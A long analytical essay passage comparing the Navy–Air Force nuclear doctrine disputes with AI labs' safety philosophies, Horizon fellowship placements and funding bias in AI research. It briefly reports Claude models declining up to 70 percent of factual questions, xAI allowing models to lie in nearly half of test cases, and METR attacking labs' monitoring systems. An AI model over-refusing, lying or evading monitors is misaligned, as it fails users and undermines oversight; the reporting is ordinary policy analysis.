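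The Air Force questioned whether Polaris could hit specific targets, stay on alert and receive orders while submerged. It also objected to finite deterrence more generally. Lieutenant General David Burchinal told the Air War College in January 1961 that the strategy invited Soviet aggression against America's allies, because a threat to destroy cities might not deter a smaller attack. In response, the Navy proposed spending more on conventional forces, which it could also supply.

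The Air Force won the dispute over targets mainly by gaining control of the planning. Strategic Air Command had asked for command of the Polaris fleet, but the Navy blocked this. Glenn Kent, the colonel who handled the matter for the Air Force, recalls in a memoir published by RAND that he persuaded his superiors to ask instead for a joint planning staff, led by the head of Strategic Air Command with an admiral as deputy. The Air Force got its joint staff in 1960. Burke compared the Navy's representatives on it to a bug encased in plastic. The staff's first war plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets.

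### RAND's critique and its briefing to McNamara

In 1959 RAND published a critique of finite deterrence by Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen. They understood its supporters to believe that the prospect of about ten million Soviet deaths would prevent an attack. They replied that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and had recovered. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might decide to attack if they compared ten million deaths from American retaliation with as many as 150 million from an American first strike.

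Wohlstetter and Rowen also rejected the popular claim that American forces could already destroy the Soviet Union several times over. The claim was based on the number of weapons the country had before a Soviet attack, but what mattered was how many would survive it. Putting missiles on submarines only partly solved the problem of survival. An enemy might track a submarine, or find it after it had fired its first missile, and some of the leaders who had to order retaliation would still be on land, exposed to attack.

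Their main argument for counterforce was that deterrence might fail, perhaps through an accident or a miscalculation. They estimated the results of a poorly coordinated Soviet attack in 1963. With no counterforce and no effective defences, 160 million Americans might die. With better-protected bombers and missiles, a modest counterforce capability and sheltered air defences, the figure might be about 60 million. They admitted that a country that can limit its own losses gives its enemy more reason to fear a first strike, and therefore more reason to strike first. They thought this danger was tolerable because even the smaller American losses would be terrible enough to keep the United States from starting a war lightly.

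The paper said its authors had no partisan motive, and parts of it support that claim. They called Polaris "extremely promising". They accused many opponents of finite deterrence of inconsistency for thinking that a surprise attack couldn't disarm either side while expecting an American counterstrike, launched under worse conditions, to save many lives. They also wanted to put relatively more effort into communications and command centres than into aircraft and missiles.

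But the paper's conclusions about money and missions suited RAND's sponsor. Wohlstetter and Rowen believed the Air Force would keep "the major role" in general war and argued that the strategic budget should grow. Those conclusions warrant more skepticism than the paper's praise for Polaris.

The distinction between weapons owned and weapons that survive is correct no matter who paid for it. It was also one of the best arguments for submarines, since it counted most heavily against bombers on known airfields. Rowen later helped to settle whether the Soviet Union could hunt the submarines down. In his introduction to Sokolski's collection, 45 years after the critique, he wrote that the Soviet Navy's inability to locate them was perhaps the most important aspect of the nuclear competition. Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 1959, and the critique admitted this. An analyst working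 for the Navy would probably have worried less about the uncertainty.

Within days of becoming Secretary of Defense in January 1961, Robert McNamara spent a day with the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that assessed the weapons of all the services. Its report sharply criticised counterforce, but also found that the threat behind minimum deterrence (another name for finite deterrence) wasn't credible enough. A few days later RAND briefed him on a form of counterforce that would spare Soviet cities. Burr thinks RAND's briefing influenced him more. In September McNamara advised Kennedy to reject minimum deterrence, though Burr says he attacked something of a straw man.

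RAND's proposal differed from the Air Force's war plan, which would have launched everything at once. As in the basing study, RAND disagreed with its sponsor about how to use the force but not about the need for a large one. The evaluation group, which was outside the Air Force, also doubted in its report that finite deterrence was credible, so RAND's objection probably had merit. But the group disagreed with RAND about counterforce, so RAND's case for it has less independent support.

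McNamara later moved towards the Navy's view. One reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, was that the services, especially the Air Force, could use counterforce to justify larger budgets. In 1964 he told President Johnson that 400 weapons could destroy nearly 30 percent of the Soviet population and almost three quarters of its industry, and that doubling the number would add little. His office used such calculations to resist Air Force requests for thousands of Minuteman missiles, and he eventually approved 1,000. By 1986 he was writing that 500 warheads or fewer would be enough to deter. McNamara had his own interest in a doctrine that limited the number of weapons, because he had to hold down the budget.

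### What the Navy said when its missiles became accurate

The Navy had changed its doctrine to suit its equipment once before. In 1949, when the Navy wanted money for very large aircraft carriers and the Air Force wanted it for the B-36 bomber, naval officers told Congress that bombing cities was immoral. The early Polaris missile was too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. According to Sapolsky, its supporters therefore argued that threatening cities was virtuous because it would prevent war. The Air Force noticed the change, and its chief of staff, Thomas White, had an assistant search for old Navy statements condemning attacks on cities, but the search found none.

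Trident II, a submarine missile the Navy introduced around 1990, is a stronger test. It was accurate enough to destroy hardened silos and command bunkers, so it gave the Navy a counterforce weapon. If doctrine simply follows sales, the Navy should have sought that accuracy as soon as it was possible and then dropped finite deterrence.

The Navy resisted counterforce for many years. Graham Spinardi traced the history in a 1990 article, which an anonymous reader summarised in *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (2021). In the 1960s a contractor offered a guidance system that corrected a missile's course by sighting a star. The Navy adopted it only under pressure from the Defense Department. The project ended in December 1969 because of fears that it would make the missile too good at counterforce, and the Navy's leaders hardly seemed to mind.

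Most of the pressure for accuracy came from outside the Navy. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, began pressing for it in 1973. Officials later worried that Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based ones, which made submarines an attractive place to put counterforce weapons. Congress chose Trident II for that mission in 1987.

Spinardi argues that the Navy long resisted counterforce because it wanted to keep a mission distinct from the Air Force's. That is plausible, but if the same interest can explain both refusing counterforce and accepting it, the explanation risks fitting any outcome. A test of the theory has to predict beforehand whether the service will seek more missions or protect the ones it has.

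Naval officers also responded differently to the same opportunity. George Miller, who had proposed the sea-based retaliatory force in 1961, became an advocate of counterforce when the Navy developed missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. He thought these missiles might let the Navy displace the Air Force. Vice Admiral Levering Smith, who ran the missile programme for many years, tried to restrain the push for accuracy because he believed a guaranteed second strike was enough. Paul Backus, the naval commander who had coined the term "finite deterrence", kept arguing after he retired for a sea-based deterrent with each side's cities as hostages, in *vulnerable homelands* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1970).

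Once the accurate Trident II missile was on its way, naval advocates praised its ability to destroy hard targets, which Burke's generation had been glad to do without. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the submarine force, said the missile fulfilled a "presidential mandate" to destroy such targets from the most survivable part of the nuclear force. Another of its articles listed as a myth the claim that the missile undermined deterrence. After the Cold War, according to the League, a speaker offered to give an older warhead the same ability with a new fuse, at "10 cents on the dollar" compared with the Air Force's plans.

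The Trident record therefore supports a modest version of the theory. The Navy spent years declining a new weapon, so it did not change its doctrine to win one. But after outsiders pushed the Navy into buying it, the weapon's supporters found reasons why the country needed it.

### The labs' safety philosophies

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study those dangers. This gives a company that fears AI a reason to build the product it sells. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that releasing gradually stronger systems lets society adapt and developers learn from mistakes. OpenAI had the best-known consumer chatbot at the time and would have wanted to release its products anyway.

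Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving away its Llama models didn't undercut its revenue. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, later than its rivals, and promoted its Grok chatbot as less censored than theirs. He said the safest AI would be one that sought the truth. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI tests its models for lying, but allows a model to lie in just under half the cases on the chosen test.

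Google DeepMind's philosophy is harder to connect to a product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on technical defences against people who misuse models and against models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Google earns most of its money from advertising and can afford this research, but it could equally afford many other research programmes. The influence of competition is clearer in the lab's Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 version said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

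These matches between a company's business and its philosophy are weak evidence of influence. Someone who already knows both can nearly always find a link, and the founders may have chosen the business because of the philosophy. Changes in a lab's position are better evidence, as they were for the Navy.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original promise had put little revenue at risk while Anthropic's models were still far from the dangerous thresholds, but keeping it in 2026 would have risked far more because the company's sales had grown. The theory predicts that a company would drop the promise at that point. But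 a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe could also conclude that pausing alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals.

Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for the labs to slow down together is consistent with the February policy. Both make restraint depend on what competitors do, so neither requires Anthropic to lose ground by itself. The company did promise unilaterally to admit outside evaluators, a real concession but a much smaller one than a pause. Its conduct would be easier to interpret if it gained a clear lead, because it could no longer give its rivals' progress as a reason not to stop.

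Meta's change looks more like the Navy's. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 it replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark, which it did not offer for download. His stated reason for caution was safety, but keeping a strong model closed also stops competitors from copying it. The change wasn't complete, however. Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that Meta had released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and Zuckerberg was again asking for lower barriers to open models.

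### Where the comparison breaks down

The armed services competed for shares of one defence budget under one civilian superior. In 1959 the Air Force's share was close to half, according to Kent's memoir, and the other services could gain from any cut to it. If McNamara accepted the Navy's doctrine, he could cancel Air Force missiles the same year. No official divides the AI market between Anthropic and OpenAI. They compete for customers and investors, and both can grow at once. A lab that persuades the government that a rival's safety philosophy is wrong may gain no new sales by doing so.

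Some founders also held their views before they started their AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 while working at Google, five years before Anthropic was founded. Musk was warning about AI in 2014. Commercial interest in their present firms can't have produced those beliefs, but it could have affected how they acted on them, including their decision to respond to a dangerous technology by building it themselves.

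### Whether rivals expose each other's weak arguments

The services criticised each other's weapons in detail. Burke argued that Atlas and Titan missiles were vulnerable and that the Air Force's plan for more than 800 Minuteman missiles was excessive. The Army and the Air Force forced the Navy to answer questions about Polaris's accuracy. Much of this argument was secret, but some reached Congress and the press. Each side also accused the other of self-interest. The Air Force's magazine, introducing Wohlstetter's 1959 article, said minimum deterrence appealed to people with a "vested interest". A month later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Do We Need Unlimited Forces for Limited War?* (1959) accused those who expected only cold and limited wars of trying to "wish away" the threat of general war.

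The Cato Institute (2013) argues that this scrutiny weakened when competition between the Navy and the Air Force eased in the 1960s. It says the two services stopped disparaging each other's nuclear weapons and began to defend the "triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together. In its view, their agreement hid flaws in the case for keeping all three, such as exaggerated claims about what a Soviet attack could destroy. The institute generally favours smaller government and lower military spending, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on those positions.

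AI companies have also exposed some of each other's weaknesses to the public. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, so it was closer to a joint inspection than to the armed services' attacks on each other. Uninvited criticism has come mostly from individuals. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing its safety tests, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible or reckless on social media.

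Rivalry can also keep criticism private. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked one of its own papers, on ChatGPT's weaknesses, to avoid seeming to attack a competitor. The Air Force didn't have to worry about how its criticism of Polaris would look, because people in Washington expected it to attack the Navy's missile. A lab that exposes a rival's faults risks having its own exposed in return, and it may also lead customers to distrust chatbots in general.

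## People from AI safety organisations in government

The fourth of the five claims is that AI safety researchers reach policymakers through channels other people lack. Critics point mainly to placement, which means putting people into government posts through paid fellowships, secondments or appointments. A placed person works inside the office, sees drafts before the public does and may write them. A lobbyist, by contrast, answers to a client and tries to persuade officials from outside, while an expert witness gives advice that officials can ignore.

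When an agency recruits somebody from an AI safety organisation and pays the salary itself, the appointment is close to ordinary government hiring. A critic then has to show that the field's allies influenced the choice, or that the appointee still serves a former employer. A paid fellow's tie to an outside funder is plain, because the funder pays the salary while the fellow does the government's work.

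### How the Horizon fellowship works

The programme critics cite most often is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington. It began in 2021 as a project of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Its published list places ten fellows at think tanks, three in executive agencies and two in Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

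Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 class. Horizon selects the fellows and trains them part-time from January to March in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. The fellows then decide which offices to approach, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Horizon introduces them and prepares them for interviews. An office can turn a fellow down. If both agree, Horizon pays the fellow for up to two years, and the office directs the work. The basic salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

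Horizon therefore decides who enters the pool and what they learn first, but it doesn't assign anyone to an office. Under the original programme, according to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants, a second term required the funder's agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. A fellow who hoped to stay would have had a reason to please the funder, though nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy ever refused a renewal over a fellow's views.

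Horizon's classes of fellows have more than doubled in size. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, counted more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 due in 2026. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five of the fellows placed went to members of Congress. The rest went to think tanks, committees and federal agencies.

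According to Binghamton's notice, over 90 percent of former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs. An earlier assessment for donors, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that everyone who had finished the programme had done so. Both figures include jobs at think tanks, so they don't show how many former fellows now work for the government.

### What the rules allow

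Politico and the Washington Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows Horizon to pay these salaries. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives a different basis for fellowships in the House of Representatives. House Rule 24 forbids private money for official business, and the House treats free labour as money. The House makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. A member shouldn't assign a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization".

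Whether a Horizon fellow can work on AI bills under this rule depends on who counts as the sponsor. If the sponsor is Horizon itself, hardly any bill could benefit it, because it takes no policy positions and sells nothing. But Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy launched Horizon, has put Anthropic shares into a non-profit. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. By his standard, Horizon's fellows would have to avoid AI, the subject offices most want them for. His group has asked Congress for stronger safeguards, though it accepts that fellowships can help understaffed offices that follow the rules.

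The Senate has its own rules, and most of the congressional offices in the Politico story were in the Senate.

### The Politico investigation and the replies

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in 2023 that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on these three senators most for AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with the heads of technology companies.

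This wasn't luck. Suppose, to invent a number, that ten of the 100 senators had Horizon fellows. If the fellows had been spread at random, the chance that all three of Schumer's lieutenants would have one is

10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98 ≈ 0.0007,

or less than one in a thousand. But fellows who know about AI look for offices that work on AI, and those offices have most use for them. The pattern proves that the fellows had access. It would look the same whether or not they changed a senator's mind.

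The offices replied that they made their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. These replies show who approved the policy, but an assistant can still influence a decision by framing the options.

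David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that using Horizon to fund the fellows looked like an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

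Good Ventures, Moskovitz's main foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body, less than a quarter of that amount. Horizon's other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. If that is the investor Joe Lonsdale's fund, Horizon took money from a man who now helps to finance the campaign against safety rules.

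### Whether Horizon selected for belief

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, but this is hard to accept for the first class. When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, it listed three things it would look for in applicants, and the first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's moral decisions.) Applicants had to be interested in working on such causes but did not need to have done so before. The public call was vaguer, with applicants asked for an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society.

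Zwetsloot ran the project from the start and says the funder had little involvement. His denial may be accurate for the classes Horizon chose once it was a separate organisation. Politico found that a page still in use in August 2022 asked for shared interests in catastrophic risk, though it also promised ideological diversity. It also found that the wording about shared interests had later disappeared.

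The people selected were more varied than the criterion suggests. One member of the first class went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which later helped arrange a briefing in the Capitol on AI's existing harms to civil rights. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon seems to have selected the first class for interest in the subject, with some tilt towards the funder's view of it. Measuring the tilt would require comparing the fellows with the applicants Horizon rejected, whose names it hasn't published.

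### Rival placements

Open Philanthropy copied the fellowship from older programmes. TechCongress, which Travis Moore founded after working for a Democratic congressman, has put 140 technologists into congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Two thirds of them later moved into public service or non-profits. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 more technologists for 2026, who will advise on subjects including AI and export controls. TechCongress says in a job notice that it takes no corporate money and that no funder supplies more than 20 percent of its budget.

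AI companies have a more direct stake in the offices they help to staff. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. Levine and Zwetsloot had both cited the AAAS as a precedent for Horizon. The companies' support makes that precedent awkward for them, because Stretton's objection applies more strongly to companies whose products Congress was preparing to regulate. It also counts against the view that only the safety movement has people in government.

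The programmes are partly connected. Impala's database entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS. The grants may have paid for training, because Open Philanthropy's first congressional fellows trained with a partner institution.

Critics of AI's present harms have had no comparable programme. Deborah Raji told Politico that her side was a loose alliance and that Open Philanthropy's grantees were far better organised. The access claim is stronger when it compares safety researchers with critics like Raji than when it compares them with the companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The companies' investors also fund political campaigning, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super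 PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that one super PAC they back planned to spend up to $125 million.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In April 2023 RAND received $5.5 million from a different sponsor, Open Philanthropy, to study the risks of advanced AI, and in May it received another $10 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had been the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then overseen technology policy in the Biden White House.

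Six months later President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about the most powerful models they trained and to share the results of safety tests. The Washington Examiner reports that shortly before the order, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to an important executive action due from the White House within days. He may have wanted to flatter his staff, but he had no reason to expect that outsiders would hear.

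In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, another former White House official at RAND, sent several people in a different donor's network a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told the recipients it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it and his name off the internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the document wasn't final. That may be true, but keeping it private also meant that opponents couldn't answer an argument he had shared with people who could affect legislation.

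This supports the access claim. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because Matheny and Alstott worked on these questions in government before RAND received the grants. Hiday said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. The grants were also small for RAND, whose revenue is several hundred million dollars a year. In the 1950s RAND could not have survived in its existing form without the Air Force, but in 2023 it could have lost Open Philanthropy's funding and kept nearly all its income. Its AI researchers might have lost their jobs, however, so it is fair to call the AI programme dependent on Open Philanthropy, but not RAND as a whole.

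### The American and British AI institutes

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement. In April 2024 the administration named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR.

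VentureBeat had reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The appointment went ahead. It is easy to defend on technical grounds, since he helped to develop the method of training models on human ratings that most AI companies use. Unlike a fellow, he was paid by the government. But his technical record doesn't answer the objection that somebody from one school of thought would decide which dangers a neutral agency measured.

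In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a similar worry about money. They wrote to NIST to ask how it would choose outside groups for research funding, and complained that work on AI safety often cited itself and escaped serious review. Politico had found a Horizon fellow on the committee's staff two months earlier, but the fellow's presence did not make the committee friendly to the field.

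The British government recruited from the same circles. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, chaired the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and agreed to sell his holdings in firms that built the largest models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, joined from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Britain had no law on frontier models, so the recruits' power came from testing and advice.

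Governments later narrowed both bodies' missions. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it is also meant to help American companies compete. The British institute has kept more of its original standing. Transformer calls it "world-leading" and notes that the government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay. The shift to security suits researchers who fear catastrophe better than it suits critics like Raji, but the politicians who oversaw it were also making AI policy friendlier to industry.

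### RAND's analysts in McNamara's Pentagon

The charge depends on the assumption that people placed in government go on serving whoever placed them. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he recruited several of RAND's analysts. Charles Hitch, who had led RAND's economists, took over the defence budget. Alain Enthoven ran the new work on systems analysis, and Henry Rowen became a deputy assistant secretary. In a 1966 profile of RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, Time credited people Collbohm had trained with starting McNamara's "management revolution".

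They applied RAND's methods to the Air Force. When it asked for a new aircraft, they wanted to know the full cost and what else the money could buy. McNamara reduced the B-70 bomber to a few prototypes and cancelled Skybolt, a missile that would have kept the Air Force's bombers useful for longer. As RAND's sponsor, the Air Force had paid to train the people who now challenged its budget requests. This made it angry at RAND and led it to build up its own analysts.

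In government, Hitch, Enthoven and Rowen served a new employer with different interests. They stopped favouring the Air Force's weapons, if they ever had, but they kept their methods and still believed that analysts could compare nuclear forces by cost and effect. Their move into government spread RAND's way of thinking there while damaging its sponsor, the Air Force. Rowen returned to RAND as its president at the start of 1967, with experience and contacts that were useful as RAND looked for civilian work.

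A former Horizon fellow in a permanent government job resembles these men fairly closely. The former fellow might come to oppose laws that Coefficient's staff want and still rank the dangers of AI as the field does. A current fellow is a weaker match, because Horizon pays the salary and may help with the next job. In its 2021 announcement, Open Philanthropy said it expected some fellows to go on to technology companies or effective altruist organisations, whereas Collbohm had no such plan for Enthoven. It added that the fellows' work there would benefit from what they had learned about policymaking and from continuing social ties.

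### What placed staff have achieved

Few government decisions can be traced to someone an AI safety organisation placed in government. The most likely example in Congress is the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office. While the fellow was there, Banks's staff also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

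Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act. According to Horizon's own profiles, one other fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to keep working in government. But many national security conservatives had their own reasons to want tighter controls on chips for China, and Banks may have needed no persuading. The fellows may have improved the drafting of a policy that was coming anyway.

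The field's defeats are easier to document. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it. Congress has also never passed the licensing regime that Alstott and Matheny recommended. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duties for powerful models, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, although AI safety groups had sponsored it. That veto is weak evidence about placement, because the groups had lobbied for the bill openly and the fellows were in Washington.

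These losses are stronger evidence against the fifth claim, harm, than against the access claim, which they don't refute, because people can have privileged access and still lose the argument. A critic who says that placed staff have given the public bad policy has to name a policy that survived, and the most important policy that RAND helped to inform lasted less than fifteen months. Chip controls are the main exception, since the Trump administration changed the rules but kept the principle.

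Access has also become more uneven. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists for spreading fear of AI. Yet that summer Horizon was recruiting for federal agencies and publicising former fellows' jobs at the State Department and the Department of War. It had also added a quicker scheme to put experienced people into executive offices.

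### Expertise that governments say they can't afford

Supporters of fellowships say that government has too few technical experts. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore recalls how he struggled in 2013 to advise his congressman on a difficult cybersecurity vote. Founders Pledge reports that less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates go into government. Companies can pay them far more, and much of the advice that reaches Congress comes from people whose employers have a stake in the answer. They argue that if nobody else pays for technical staff, lobbyists will explain the technology to Congress. Zwetsloot says he would prefer permanent government experts and hopes that programmes like his will become unnecessary.

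Congress once had such experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in the 1990s, after about 750 reports. By the end, the office cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who broadly approves of private fellowships, asked why Congress relies on the technology industry for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself".

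The price of Horizon's fellows supports his argument. At the 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow's salary and stipends for benefits and training come to $150,000 a year. For 35 fellows that is $5.25 million, about a ninth of what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying last year. Congress could easily afford this, but its members are reluctant to vote for the spending because, as Kosar explains, many voters think Congress already has too many staff.

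Free labour makes that reluctance easier to sustain. An office that receives a skilled fellow every year has less reason to fight for a permanent post, and after a few years it may be unable to handle the subject without a fellow. The Air Force had come to rely on RAND in this way by 1962. No fellowship is nearly that important to Congress yet. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* describes a precaution against such reliance. An office can't host a TechCongress fellow two years in a row, because ethics rules forbid using fellows to replace regular staff.

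The House permits outside-paid fellows on the understanding that the fellowship mainly benefits the fellow's education, not the office. That makes it awkward to defend Horizon and TechCongress, as people usually do, by arguing that Congress badly needs the help.

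## Do conclusions in AI safety vary with who pays?

Privileged access to government does more harm if the advice leans towards whoever paid for it. To test for this bias, one would ideally ask many researchers the same question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction, assign them at random to different sponsors, and ask them again some years later.

Nobody can assign careers at random, but an investigator could follow people who applied for the same grant and compare those who won it with those who narrowly missed it. If F₀ and F₁ are the funded group's average estimates before and after, and U₀ and U₁ are the unfunded group's, the effect of the money is roughly

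(F₁ − F₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funded group's estimate rises from 20 to 25 percent and the unfunded group's from 12 to 16 percent. The final gap is nine percentage points. Eight of those points existed before anyone was paid, so they come from the funder's choice of people, and the money explains the remaining one. A critic who saw only a survey taken at the end could easily blame pressure for all nine.

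American intelligence agencies came fairly close to such a test in 1960, when they forecast Soviet missile numbers from shared evidence. AI safety has no test as good. METR attacked monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept the task roughly constant, but the same evaluator did both. Most research on money and AI compares what people cite or study, and hardly any compares their conclusions.

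### Citations and topics

The largest study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), measures citations. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses each paper's acknowledgements to identify its funders. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

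Another of their comparisons exaggerates the difference. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding. They appear to have divided each group's h-index by its number of papers, which was 570 divided by 4,801 for the company-funded group and 893 divided by 25,190 for the other. (An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each.) But a group's h-index usually grows more slowly than its size, so a smaller group tends to score higher on this ratio even if its papers are no better.

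The evidence that company-funded research is insular is also weak. Company-funded papers cited one another 2 percent more than average, but each of the other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite its own work. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. They took this to mean that funding type explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives about 2 percent. Many of the citations may also be to useful software that a company gave away, such as Meta's PyTorch.

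The study covers AI in general and stops in 2022. It supports the idea that companies fund prominent work, but it doesn't distinguish alarming papers from reassuring ones.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer to AI safety by measuring what papers are about. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with help from an OpenAI model. Papers with authors at several institutions counted partly towards each.

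The companies focused on aligning and testing models before release, and the universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and copyright. They found these words in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers.

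Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect these risks. In the study's own count, though, universities hardly did better, and safety and reliability made up a larger share of company research (16 percent) than of university research (12 percent). The table covers three individual topics, which are more revealing than the totals. It gives the number of papers on each topic and their share of the group's output, calculated from the study's totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

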